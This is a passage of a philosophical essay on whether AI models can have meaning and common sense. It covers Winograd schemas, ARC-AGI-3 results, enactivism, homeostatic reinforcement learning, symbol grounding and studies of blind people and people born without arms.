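An early test came from Terry Winograd, who around 1970 wrote SHRDLU, a program that could discuss and move toy blocks. He later lost faith in that approach and taught Heidegger to computer science students at Stanford. His most famous example is the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" means the councilmen, but changing "feared" to "advocated" makes it mean the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader has to know something about councils and protests to tell who "they" are.

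In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed a collection of such pairs as a test of machine intelligence, an alternative to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Guessing would get half of them right, but the sentences were meant to defeat programs that relied on counting which words go together, and for several years they did. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Kocijan and colleagues, recounts that by 2019 large language models fine-tuned on similar sentences were scoring above 90 per cent. Some of the sentences had turned out to contain accidental clues. Researchers then built a larger set, WinoGrande, and filtered out items that word associations gave away. The best systems of 2019 scored between 59 and 79 per cent on it, compared with 94 for people. Later models closed most of that gap.

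The result counts against the prediction that handling such sentences would require a body. It is weaker evidence that the models have a Background, because they don't have to discover what is relevant. Each question offers two candidates and contains the one fact that decides between them. Dreyfus had made the same complaint about the tiny artificial domains, or "microworlds", in which programs like SHRDLU operated.

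Open-ended tasks are closer to his horse race, though evidence about them is less systematic. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick describes asking Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than twenty minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment salespeople about park and water projects before the contracts went out to bid. It then read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Nobody had told it that such agendas mattered. This is one user's trial, and it doesn't show that the plan, though plausible, would be profitable. Mollick still finds areas where the model falls well behind people, but says the gaps are no longer simple errors and have become harder to describe.

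The same model provides some evidence about bodily know-how. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, against 29.8 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The company also says the model is much better at controlling robots, even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. If the figures hold up, a system without needs or a body of its own has acquired a fair amount of what Dreyfus thought could be learned only through having a body.

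### Games without instructions

Dreyfus would probably reply that borrowed common sense fails in situations nobody has written about. Testing this requires such situations, and ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 handmade puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, comes close to providing them. Players get no instructions and have to find out what each action does, what the goal is, and how the rules change from one level to the next. The designers removed cultural knowledge as far as they could, and people with no special training can solve every game.

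The best score on ARC-AGI-3 at release was 0.50 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded attempts by two models that did no better, and finds three common kinds of failure. In a game about dipping a bucket in paint, Claude Opus 4.7 had learned to turn and dip the bucket by its sixth step, but never combined the two actions into a plan. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves. In a third game, Opus cleared the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but the model kept to its theory and never recovered.

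The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* said these failures probably support critics who call language models sophisticated pattern matchers. The Breakout mistake does look like pattern matching. But some of the trouble came from the official test setup, which discarded most of a model's reasoning between moves and would probably make a person play badly too. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. It solved all six levels of the paint game, where no leading model had got past the first under the official setup.

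Then in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9 per cent with a set-up that preserved its reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. Nobody had told Astra what mattered in the games, whereas Pengi had been given that information by its programmers. Dreyfus could still call the games microworlds, since they are small and tidy compared with a racecourse.

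### A Background or a substitute for one?

Astra turned each game into compact logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play, which was not much like skilled coping. A small open-source model from Tufa Labs, which won ARC Prize's first milestone award, played by writing and running Python code. To Dreyfus this would have looked like the detached problem-solving that people fall back on when coping breaks down.

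That doesn't make it a mere substitute, since people also form explicit theories when they face a strange game. Searle's own regress argument also implies that explicit rules can't be enough, because something has to pick out the features worth a rule and then apply the rule correctly. In a trial by the software company Agno, a small Gemini model scored 37.33 on the public games by itself and 96.42 with notes on them from a stronger model. Much of the know-how for these games can evidently be written down, but the notes helped only because the small model could already read and use them.

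A model's errors could be more informative than its scores. Searle's turf farm example suggests giving a model familiar orders in unfamiliar workplaces, without hinting at what each workplace requires. If the order is to cut the grass and the model wrongly tells someone to mow the turf, it is probably relying on how the words "cut" and "grass" are usually used together. If it tells them to slice the turf into strips too thick to roll up, it has made a new employee's mistake, because it understands what the order is for but lacks practice.

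Researchers could also redraw a game in new shapes and colours while keeping its rules. If surface resemblance caused a mistake like the Breakout one, the mistake should appear with some drawings and not others. People make such mistakes too, so the comparison has to include human players, and it should also cover what players do after the mistake. A player with a feel for the game notices that things are going badly and tries something else, which Opus failed to do on its second level.

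Models can also be tested on facts so obvious that people seldom write them down, such as that steak doesn't contain concrete. If models get their common sense only from explicit statements, they should make more mistakes about these facts than about others. If they don't, text must convey more of the Background than its individual sentences state. Mollick's remark that the remaining gaps are hard to describe hints at the second possibility, but it is only an impression.

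None of these experiments would satisfy Haugeland, because a model could handle every order on the turf farm correctly and still not care whether the customer got a lawn. For that indifference to count against the model's having content, he would have to show that it changes what the order means to the model. An employee who has stopped caring about the job still knows what "cut the grass" means. Haugeland could answer that the employee cares about other things, such as getting home, and that the model cares about nothing.

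## Whether meaning needs a living body with something at stake

Haugeland complained that computers don't care about anything, but he left open what a system would need to care. Some biologists and philosophers answer that things matter only to a system that has to keep itself going, and that the simplest such system is a living cell. They call their approach enactivism, because they think a living thing makes sense of its world by acting in it.

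### A cell that makes itself

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for "self-making". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components, including the boundary that separates it from its surroundings. In a cell, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue.

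In *Teleosemantics and the free energy principle*, Mann and Pain (2022) compare a bacterium in water with a drop of ink. The ink soon spreads until nothing separates it from the water, while the bacterium goes on controlling what crosses its membrane. Candle flames and hurricanes also keep their shape for a while, but in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) distinguish them from cells, which make their own parts. A cell's enzymes speed up the reactions that supply material and energy for making more enzymes, and the cell dies if this cycle stops.

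Many bacteria swim towards sugar. *E. coli*, for example, compares the current concentration with that of a few seconds earlier, and changes direction less often while the level is rising. The philosopher Evan Thompson (2012) explains that sucrose is food for the bacteria and that more of it is better than less. Sucrose is food because a bacterium's metabolism can use it to keep the cell going, not because of its chemistry alone. Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, likewise hold that what glucose means to a bacterium doesn't reduce to the chemical properties of glucose. Enactivists call this way of giving things meaning "sense-making".

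However, the biochemist Julius Adler reported in 1969 that bacteria also swim towards some chemicals that they can't use. Receptors trigger the swimming, whether or not the bacterium can use the chemical they detect. An enactivist therefore has to explain how sugar's usefulness as food gives meaning to a response that depends on the receptors.

### Better and worse

The philosopher Hans Jonas described the underlying idea in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). An organism constantly exchanges matter with its surroundings and would die if it stopped, so its existence depends on what it does. Jonas thought this gives every organism a concern for its own existence. He thought the self-steering torpedo had no such concern, though some founders of cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, had used it as an example of a purposeful machine.

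Thompson developed this into a theory of mind in *Mind in Life* (2007). According to *Could all life be sentient* (2025), the theory's central thesis is that explaining mind requires the same concepts of individuality, agency, sense-making and value as explaining life. The thesis doesn't by itself imply that bacteria feel anything, since being able to respond to a stimulus is different from being able to feel.

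In 2005, Ezequiel Di Paolo found a gap in the original theory. Suppose a cell stays alive as long as its energy reserve, on a scale from 0 to 100, is above zero. A cell at 5 produces itself just as a cell at 90 does, so self-production distinguishes being alive from being dead but doesn't make 90 better than 5. Di Paolo added the requirement of adaptivity, which means that the organism must register whether its condition is improving or deteriorating and regulate itself accordingly. Barandiaran and Moreno argue that adaptivity requires a regulatory subsystem partly independent of the metabolism it regulates. Because of such additions, Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) consider the common label "autopoietic enactivism" potentially misleading.

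The addition is sensible, but it makes the contrast with machines less sharp, because engineers have long known how to build systems that monitor and correct a quantity. If machines lack what meaning needs, it is because their control systems don't serve a self-producing body.

### Who decides what is relevant?

Jaeger, a biologist turned philosopher, uses self-production to explain the ability that Dreyfus thought computers lacked. Jaeger and colleagues say that organisms live in a "large world", where problems are poorly defined and clues are scarce or misleading. Which properties of water are relevant, for example, depends on the organism as well as on the water. A paramecium, which is a single cell, has to drill through water as if it were syrup, while a porpoise is barely affected by its stickiness and needs a streamlined body.

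Jaeger and colleagues argue that nothing can be relevant to a system that has no goals. An organism has at least one goal of its own, staying alive, because it consists of processes that must keep rebuilding one another. An algorithm works in a "small world" whose possible states, actions and goals someone else has defined. They say this is also true of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, because the designers define the reward. Giving the program several small worlds and a rule for choosing among them would only give it a larger small world. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) extends the conclusion to future systems in its subtitle, which says that artificial agents "are not (and won't be) proper agents".

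But evolution supplied the bacterium's frame too. The bacterium senses most attractants through a few kinds of inherited receptor, and it didn't choose what they detect. If the bacterium is still an agent despite this, a frame that came from elsewhere can't be enough to disqualify a program. Jaeger could answer that nobody gave the bacterium the goal of staying alive, since its parts keep it alive simply by working together. That difference is real, but it is again the difference between self-producing systems and other systems, and describing it in terms of frames adds little.

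Jaeger and colleagues also argue that no set of formal rules could fully describe how organisms find what is relevant. They rely on a regress like the one Dreyfus found in Minsky's frames, and compare their conclusion with Gödel's proof that any sufficiently rich formal system leaves some truths unprovable. The comparison is loose, because Gödel's theorems are about mathematical systems and have no direct consequences for organisms. And even if no list of relevant features can be complete, people manage without one, and so did GPT-6 Astra in the puzzle games.

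### When survival and selection disagree

Staying alive and having descendants usually go together, so the enactivists' standard of success often agrees with the one Millikan derives from selected functions. For example, a mule's thirst succeeds by both standards when it leads the mule to drink, because drinking keeps the mule alive, as it did its horse and donkey ancestors. But mules are nearly always sterile, so their reproductive organs fail to do what they were selected for, even though nothing is wrong with them by the enactivists' standard of self-maintenance.

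The two standards conflict more seriously in the desert spider *Stegodyphus lineatus*. The mother feeds her young with fluid from her own body, and then they eat her. Suppose some state of her nervous system responds to the young and starts this process. The state succeeds by the standard of past selection, because it helped earlier mothers' young to survive, but it fails by the standard of her own survival, because it leads to her death whenever it works.

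An enactivist could say that the family or lineage, rather than the individual, maintains itself. But lineages persist through reproduction and selection, so this would largely bring back the rival theory. An enactivist could also recognise other sources of norms. *Transforming Agency* (2024) says that people's goals go beyond biological values, and describes a person as a "mesh of habits" that asserts its own identity through action. A smoker's habit, for example, maintains itself while damaging the lungs. This makes sense for people, but it doesn't help with the spider, which can't form a habit of being eaten because it dies the first time.

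Swampman needs food and warmth from the moment he leaves the swamp, so enactivists can say that things go well or badly for him. Millikan can't, because Swampman has no history of selection. Enactivists should deny that things go well or badly for a trained network, because it has no body to keep alive, but its history might count as selection on Millikan's theory. A sceptic about machines therefore can't simply combine the two theories, because each gives reason to accept a case that the other gives reason to reject.

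Mann and Pain bring the theories closer together. They start from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, the idea that living systems stay stable by avoiding unexpected sensory states. They argue that a system that persists this way also meets Millikan's conditions for having a proper function. If so, swimming towards sugar could acquire a function within one bacterium's life, because earlier swims fed the cell that is swimming now. The spider's last act would remain an exception. Their claim is mainly about mathematical models, and they leave open which real systems the models fit.

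### The argument against machines

The enactive case against content in machines has several steps:

1. A state is about something only if it can be right or wrong for the system that has it.
2. A state can be right or wrong for a system only if things can go better or worse for that system.
3. Things can go better or worse only for a system that must keep itself going by its own activity.
4. Living bodies must keep themselves going in this way.
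5. Learning machines don't have to.
6. So the states of learning machines aren't about anything.

Line 5 is true of today's language models. A model's weights stay on a disk without any effort by the model, and they don't deteriorate when it gives a wrong answer. Companies withdraw models that disappoint them, but people and other machines keep the hardware powered and repaired.

Line 3 is harder to defend. *Transforming Agency* says an agent must mark itself off as an individual, follow norms of its own, and be the main source of its interactions with its surroundings. A bacterium meets these conditions through its metabolism, but the paper allows that mental and sensorimotor life can also be a basis for agency. If a pattern of habits can supply norms, an artificial system might have such a pattern without a metabolism. Enactivists could insist that habits supply norms only in a living body,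 but they would then have to explain what the body adds once the habits sustain themselves.

### Machines with something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio accept much of this argument and apply it to the design of machines. They say that researchers who define intelligence as achieving goals have left out the question "whose goals?" They propose giving a machine the overriding goal of preserving itself. In animals, survival depends on homeostasis, which keeps temperature, blood sugar and other internal conditions within limits compatible with life. Man and Damasio would give robots a similar process, drawing on soft robotics, which builds machines from flexible materials. They expect such robots to have equivalents of feelings and to function better in varied environments.

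Man and Damasio later tested part of the idea with Hartmut Neven of Google. Their paper, *Need is All You Need* (2022), criticises earlier "homeostatic" programs for protecting arbitrary numbers that had no necessary effect on how the programs worked. Their network sorts images of handwritten digits, and after every hundred images or so it can "ingest" a digit or reject it. Ingesting a digit from 0 to 4 lowers the network's learning rate, the size of the adjustment it makes after each example, and ingesting a digit from 5 to 9 raises it. The network first simulates both choices on recent images, and it ingests the digit only if that would make it more accurate.

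The researchers then kept swapping the labels of randomly chosen digits, so that a zero might count as a nine. An ordinary network with a constant learning rate did best when there were no swaps. Its accuracy fell almost to chance when labels were swapped every hundred images, while the vulnerable network continued to learn.

These results don't show that vulnerability caused the improvement. In the algorithm that Man and colleagues published, the change in the learning rate depends on the label the network gives a digit, not on the digit itself. If the network mistakes a 3 for an 8, its learning rate changes as if the digit were an 8. They compare the network to someone who has to tell coffee from beer, but under this rule, beer mistaken for coffee would wake the drinker up. The advantage may come from trying different learning rates and keeping the better one. The experiment compared the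 network with others whose rates were constant or changed randomly, but not with one that tested rates without ingesting digits.

### Reward as the relief of a need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, had already given needs a mathematical form. They represent the state of an animal's body as a list of quantities, H = (h₁, h₂, …, h_N), such as temperature and blood glucose. Each quantity has an ideal value, or set point, h*. The animal's drive is its distance from the set points:

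D(H) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The numbers n and m determine how steeply drive grows with distance. The reward for an action is the fall in drive that follows it:

r = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)

If glucose is the only quantity, with a set point of 100 and n = m = 1, drive is just the gap between the animal's glucose level and 100. An animal at 70 has a drive of 30. It eats a portion worth 20 units and reaches 90, where its drive is 10, so the reward is 30 − 10 = 20. It eats another portion and reaches 110, where its drive is again 10, so the reward is 10 − 10 = 0. The same food therefore gives a reward of 20 or 0, depending on the state of the body.

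Other settings also make food more rewarding to a hungrier animal. With n = 4 and m = 2, drive is the square of the gap. A portion of 20 units is then worth 800 to an animal 30 units short and 1,200 to one 40 units short.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points, provided it values immediate rewards more than later ones. Suppose, in the simpler version, the animal starves until its glucose is 5 and then overeats until it reaches 110. Its rewards are −65 and 85, which add up to 20, the same as it earned by eating two portions. If a reward one step later counts for only 0.9 as much, starving first earns 11.5, while eating at once still earns 20.

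A real animal would be dead at 5, but the formula doesn't mark that point. Self-production without adaptivity provided no distinction between better and worse. This formula has the opposite problem, because it assigns every state a degree of better or worse but makes none fatal. Programmers can add a rule that ends the simulation when glucose falls too low, but the run would then end because of the rule rather than the lack of glucose.

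### Is a simulated need a need?

Keramati and Gutkin intended their theory as an account of animals and tested it with simulated agents. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* extends the approach with artificial agents. In a simulation like the one above, a programmer could rename the variable "glucose" as "savings" without changing the results. The program regulates the variable, but it would run equally well with the value at 5 or at 100.

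A robot that has to find its charger before its battery runs out is different, because the battery powers the computer that looks for the charger. If the robot misjudges the distance, it stops. The learning rate in the experiment by Man and colleagues falls in between. It affects the network's ability to learn, but the computer would keep running whatever the rate was.

Jaeger and colleagues would say that the robot's motivation comes from outside, because engineers gave it the goal of recharging. But animals don't choose to get thirsty or decide what their body temperature should be either. A better reason to deny that the robot has needs like an animal's is that it doesn't build or repair itself. A robot with a flat battery can be recharged after a year in a cupboard and work again, whereas a starved animal decays. This difference has exceptions, since some bacteria survive for years as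 dormant spores.

The robot seems to need electricity in a modest sense, but the simulated animal doesn't seem to need glucose in any sense. It is less clear whether the robot's need makes anything matter to it. If things can matter only to something that feels, even a bacterium's need for sugar may not be enough. If feeling isn't required, enactivists have to explain why things matter to a system that produces its own parts but not to one that depends on a battery.

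### Mattering and being about something

Even if the enactivists are right that nothing matters to a machine, they still need the first two lines of their argument to show that its states aren't about anything. A serious objection to those lines is that having something at stake may explain why a state matters to its owner without explaining what the state is about.

People have always depended on oxygen, but nobody had a thought specifically about it until chemists began to isolate it in the 1770s. A person can also wonder whether a distant planet has moons when nothing in their life depends on the answer. An enactivist can reply that only a creature with needs could have become curious about planets. Even if that's true, the need for food and warmth doesn't explain why the thought is about that planet and not another.

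An experiment that Keramati and Gutkin modelled shows the same problem in a simpler case. Each day, animals received a signal and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared, because the animals learned to counteract it when they noticed the signal. On the ninth day the signal came without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. The set point explains why this was bad for them. But the state that the signal produced might have represented that ethanol was coming, that an injection was coming, or that the body was about to cool. The rise in temperature would have been equally bad for them in each case.

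Enactivists could say that having something at stake makes error possible, and that something else determines the particular content. This position is better, but it assumes that only the system's own welfare can make error possible. If Millikan is right, the spider's state can be correct even though it leads to the spider's death. Selection would then supply a standard of correctness that the spider's own welfare doesn't.

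Some philosophers in this tradition set weaker requirements for content. Henri São Paulo's *Para uma biosemântica deflacionária* (2026) separates content from representation. On his account, an organism's activity has content if it is subject to standards of correctness, which may or may not include truth. A bacterium's swimming could then have content even if Hutto and Myin are right that the bacterium represents nothing. But this would not settle whether a language model has states about Warsaw, because a model could lack the bacterium's kind of content and still have states that represent the city correctly or incorrectly.

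Suppose an insulin pump's controller has learned, from the effects of earlier doses, to keep a patient's glucose close to a set point. If it registers a level of 90 mg/dL when the true level is 50, the patient may be in danger, but the pump is not. Enactivists would say that the mistake exists only for the patient and the doctors. Yet the controller gave the wrong dose because its internal state did not match the patient's glucose, and the learning that shaped this state depended on such matches. This explains the mistake without referring to the pump's own safety.

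## What senses and movement add to concepts

The insulin pump's controller has a sensor in the patient's body, so its internal state changes when the patient's glucose does. A language model trained on text has no sensor. Many people who accept that the pump's state is about glucose would deny that the model has states about water or coconuts, because they think a word can mean something to a system only if the system can connect the word with things it sees, touches or does.

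### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's retelling, the learner knows no language at all. Each string of characters it looks up leads only to more characters, and nothing in the dictionary connects any of them to a horse or a river. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem.

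Harnad was criticizing programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, such as Winograd's SHRDLU, whose programmer had decided in advance what "block" stood for. He thought a system could solve the problem by tying its symbols to sensory representations. Some of these preserve the shape that an object projects onto the senses, while others keep only the features that help to tell one category from another. He expected neural networks to be good at producing both. A language model is a neural network, but its only input is text, so it still seems to be stuck in the dictionary, with lists of numbers in place of the characters.

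The octopus that Bender and Koller described in 2020 is in much the same position, except that it has intercepted messages instead of definitions. They predicted that the islanders would eventually notice it was impersonating one of them, for example when one asked it how to build a coconut catapult. Language models now often answer such questions plausibly, so Coelho Mollo and Millière drop the prediction and suppose that the islanders might never notice. Without the prediction, the story is harder to refute but less informative, because it no longer makes a claim that an experiment could check. It relies instead on the intuition that the octopus's messages mean nothing to the octopus, however good they are.

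The Alignment Forum post *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* describes a more hopeful variant, in which a detailed encyclopaedia of the world is written in Linear A, a Minoan script that nobody can read. The encyclopaedia is almost useless by itself, but anyone who also had a short text in both Linear A and English could translate the script and read everything. Nearly all the information would still come from the encyclopaedia. If sensory contact works like the short text, a system might need very little of it. But the short text only helps a reader who already understands English, and the example doesn't explain how that understanding arose.

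### Linking words to sensations

Harnad's solution is an example of sensorimotor grounding, the connection of words or concepts to perception and movement in the same system. A person's concept of football may be linked to the movement of kicking, the look of a pitch and the sound of a boot on a ball. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that these sensory and motor states are representations too. How an inner picture of a pitch can be about a pitch is just as puzzling as how an inner word can be about football. If the picture is about the pitch because it resembles it, then the mind is connected to the world by that resemblance rather than by the link between the word and the picture.

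A defender of Harnad could give the better answer that the pitch itself causes the picture, by way of light and the eye. That is true, and it explains why the senses seem so important. But this answer relies on the causal connection, which Coelho Mollo and Millière already include among their conditions for referential grounding, along with a suitable history of selection. They only deny that the connection has to run through the system's own senses. The dispute is therefore over whether a causal connection through other people's eyes and writing is enough.

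The 2023 version of their paper uses a thought experiment to separate the two kinds of grounding. Millions of people have a brain implant from birth, called a sensorigraph, that records everything they sense and every movement they make. Engineers train a network, the S-model, on these recorded lifetimes. The network receives a few seconds of someone's recording and predicts the next few seconds, as a language model predicts the next token. After enough training, it could continue any recording so convincingly that nobody could tell the result from a recording of a real life.

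The S-model would have extensive sensorimotor grounding, since its states for the word "apple" would be richly linked to the look, taste and weight of apples. But it would never have picked up an apple. It would have only records of what people sensed and did, just as a language model has only records of what people wrote. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that links between words and sensations don't by themselves make the S-model's states about apples, and that the lack of such links doesn't show that a language model's states aren't about apples.

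They concede that the recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, and they place both systems on a continuum, but this concession matters more than they suggest. If prediction favours states that track whatever produced the data, as they argue for text, then the case for states about apples is much stronger for the S-model than for a language model, because apples shaped its data in many more ways. The thought experiment shows that linking words to sensations isn't enough, but not that sensory data make no difference.

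### Meaning from relations among concepts

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that meaning comes largely from conceptual role, the way a concept relates to other concepts. Knowing what "bachelor" means, for example, involves connecting it with "unmarried" and "male". If they are right, having only a dictionary to learn from is less of a handicap than Harnad thought, because a large enough network of these relations makes up most of what there is to learn.

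The idea that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words works best for words such as "and" and "or", which, unlike "coconut", don't stand for anything in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that relations fully determine the meaning of these words, so a model that learns the relations has learned the meaning.

Several experiments suggest that relations among words also reflect how things in the world are arranged. Patel and Pavlick drew small maps out of text characters and showed GPT-3, an early large language model, how a few direction words matched positions on them. It could then handle maps and direction words it had not seen, even when the researchers rotated the whole map. Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 vision models trained only on images. A linear mapping, which applies the same simple transformation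 to every item, could convert one kind of model's representations into the other's with some precision, and larger models corresponded more closely. Merullo and colleagues found that a linear mapping from a vision model into a language model was often enough to produce accurate captions for pictures.

These mappings are like the short bilingual text in the Linear A story. A simple transformation can line up a text model with a vision model only if the text model already has much of the right structure.

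But one structure can fit many subjects, so having the right structure doesn't guarantee being about the right things. Imagine a planet that is a mirror image of ours, where people write in mirror-image English. They write that most people favour their "right" hands and that a clock's hand moves to the "right" from twelve, but what they call right is what we would call left. Every sentence in their libraries matches a sentence in ours, so a reader couldn't work out which side "right" refers to by studying only the relations between words. Our word refers to our right because it comes from us.

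A purely relational theory leaves out the causal history that Coelho Mollo and Millière add. That history doesn't have to include the learner's own hands. A model trained on our books has learned "right" from people on this planet, even though it has no right side.

David Chalmers considers a more extreme case in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), where he defends the possibility of "pure thinkers", beings that can think although they have never been able to sense anything. A pure thinker could plausibly do arithmetic, since nobody learns that 7 is prime through the senses. It is much harder to believe that one could think about coconuts, because nothing seems to connect it to coconuts rather than to anything else. A language model is in a better position, because it has been shaped by text that coconuts partly influenced. If Chalmers is right, line 1 of the sceptic's argument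 is too strong when X is sensation and the conclusion is that there is no thought at all. The sceptic can still maintain that particular kinds of thought require sensation.

### Solving the problem or getting round it

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that language models only appear to have solved Harnad's symbol grounding problem, and in fact circumvent it by using content that people have already grounded.

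They compare two ways in which a person in a situation *h* might find something out. The person can consult reliable texts and interpret them, which yields a set of propositions, P_human(*h*). Or the person can ask a language model and interpret its output, which yields another set, P_AI(*h*). The model's answer is sound if

P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*)

which means that the answer contains nothing that a well-informed person couldn't have got from the texts. Anything else in the answer is a hallucination, even if it happens to be true. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, reliable texts support "Canberra", so "Sydney" falls outside the set. When a prompt is ambiguous, a stricter test requires the answer to be sound for everyone who might have typed it. A safe reply to "How big is a bat?" would have to suit both the zoologist and the cricketer.

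The framework also includes a direct relation between people and the world, representing experience, such as seeing that snow is white. The model's route lacks this relation, which is why Floridi and colleagues think the model doesn't solve the problem. Its apparent grasp of meaning derives from human experience and practices.

However, the definition of soundness makes no use of experience, since the human benchmark also comes from texts. In both routes, a person turns the words into propositions. This is a sensible way to measure whether a model is reliable, but it can't show that the model's own states have no meaning, because the framework leaves the meaning of the output to the user.

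The claim that language models depend on people's experience is stronger. If nobody had ever experienced anything, there would be no texts to learn from, and Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that language models differ substantially from animals in relying completely on other people. But most of us also came to think about quarks by "exploiting content that people have already grounded". Unlike a language model, a physics student acquired some of her other concepts, such as those of tables and cats, by encountering the things themselves.

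Cojocariu thinks these encounters have to come first. A cat stalking a mouse is in close contact with it and uses no words. A child who learns the word "cat" has already seen, heard and stroked cats, and she attaches the word to a pattern those encounters have formed. At first she can only point at a dog and say "dog!" Later she can also say that a dog is an animal that barks, and she then has to coordinate the two uses. Cojocariu says they can't come in any other order. In his view, language models have the second use of words without the first, and more text won't give them the first.

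This is a believable account of how children learn "dog", but it is too strict as a requirement on every concept, because people regularly learn words for things they have not encountered. Most people know that uranium is radioactive without ever encountering any, and a child may hear about wolves for years before she sees one at a zoo. Cojocariu sometimes uses his term for these patterns of experience to mean all of a person's patterns together. In that sense of the term, he could say that a person needs to encounter some things before language can extend her thoughts to others. Researchers would then need experiments to find out how far language can extend them and which senses a person can do without.

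### People who have never seen a colour or moved an arm

David Hume wrote that a blind man can form no notion of colours. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), the psychologists Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared what sighted people and people blind from birth know about how animals look. The two groups agreed fairly well about animals' size, shape and texture, and least well about their colour.

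To explain that result, the researchers suggest that blind people infer much of an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a stoat is a small mammal can infer that it has fur and four legs, but somebody has to tell her that it is brown. If blind people instead learned about appearance by remembering what sighted people tell them, the result would be odd, because colour is the easiest of these features to put into words.

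A language model might do better than a blind person on the colours of animals because it has read much more about them, but this wouldn't show whether it could see. The blind participants are more useful as evidence about what content requires. When a woman blind from birth believes that stoats are brown, the colour of stoats makes her belief true or false, so by the usual test the belief is about a colour. She can't check it by looking, and she doesn't know what brown looks like, but neither limitation means that she is thinking only about the word "brown".

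Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza carried out a comparable test for movement. According to one influential theory, people understand an action they see by simulating it with the brain areas that control their own movements. People born without arms, or with very short ones, have never reached or grasped with a normal arm, so by this theory they should have trouble understanding other people's reaching and grasping. *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (2016) reports that, despite some individual variation, they did about as well as others at perceiving and interpreting arm movements.

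Neither study shows that people could manage without any senses or movement. The blind participants had touched cats and heard dogs bark, and the people without arms had watched thousands of arm movements and could move other parts of their bodies. Cojocariu could accept both results and say each group had plenty of encounters to build on, but he would have to give up the idea that each concept needs the kind of experience that normally goes with it. His objection to language models would then be that they have no sensory starting point at all, and studies of people born without one sense can't settle whether that matters.

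### How much of the senses text conveys

In a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared language models with people, using people's ratings of, for example, how strongly a word is associated with smell or hand movements. The models matched people better on features that have little to do with the body than on sensory and motor ones.

We would expect this pattern if experience added something to concepts that text conveys poorly, but it is weaker evidence about what the models' states refer to. Someone who has lost her sense of smell might give "coffee" an unusual rating for smell, yet she still thinks about coffee. A poor match with human ratings therefore supports the view that a model's concept differs from ours, but not the view that the model has no concept.

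A later study, *Words that make SENSE* (2026), found that text alone carries some sensory and motor information. It used three systems that had learned from text to represent words as lists of numbers. The researchers trained a separate program to use these numbers to predict how people rate words on 11 sensory and motor scales. On all 11 scales, the program had a lower squared error than a baseline that gave every word the average rating.

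Its errors were largest for sight and hearing. But the size of a squared error also depends on how much the ratings vary, so this alone doesn't show that text conveys those senses worst. If people rate nearly every word close to zero for taste but spread their ratings for sight across the whole scale, a program that always guesses zero for taste could make smaller errors than a much better program makes for sight.

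The predictions also agreed with people's judgments about invented words. Invented words don't refer to anything people could have encountered, so some sensory associations must come from the form of the word itself. The researchers found regular connections of this kind between parts of words and interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state.

These results and those of Xu and colleagues could both be right if text contains a fair amount of information about the senses, but not enough for a model to reproduce what people know from having bodies. A program trained on people's ratings, like a probe, can find information that a language model doesn't use.

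### Pictures without a point of view

An obvious remedy is to train models on pictures as well. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one network that encodes images and another that encodes captions. The two networks learn to give an image and its own caption similar representations, and to give mismatched pairs different ones. CLIP can then pick the best caption for a picture that was not in its training data.

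Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that CLIP is a worse candidate for referential grounding than a language model trained only on text, although engineers routinely call models like CLIP "grounded". CLIP's training rewards it for matching images with captions, and they say there is no obvious pressure on its states to track anything beyond that. A text model whose raters care about truth has a standard of success that depends on the world.

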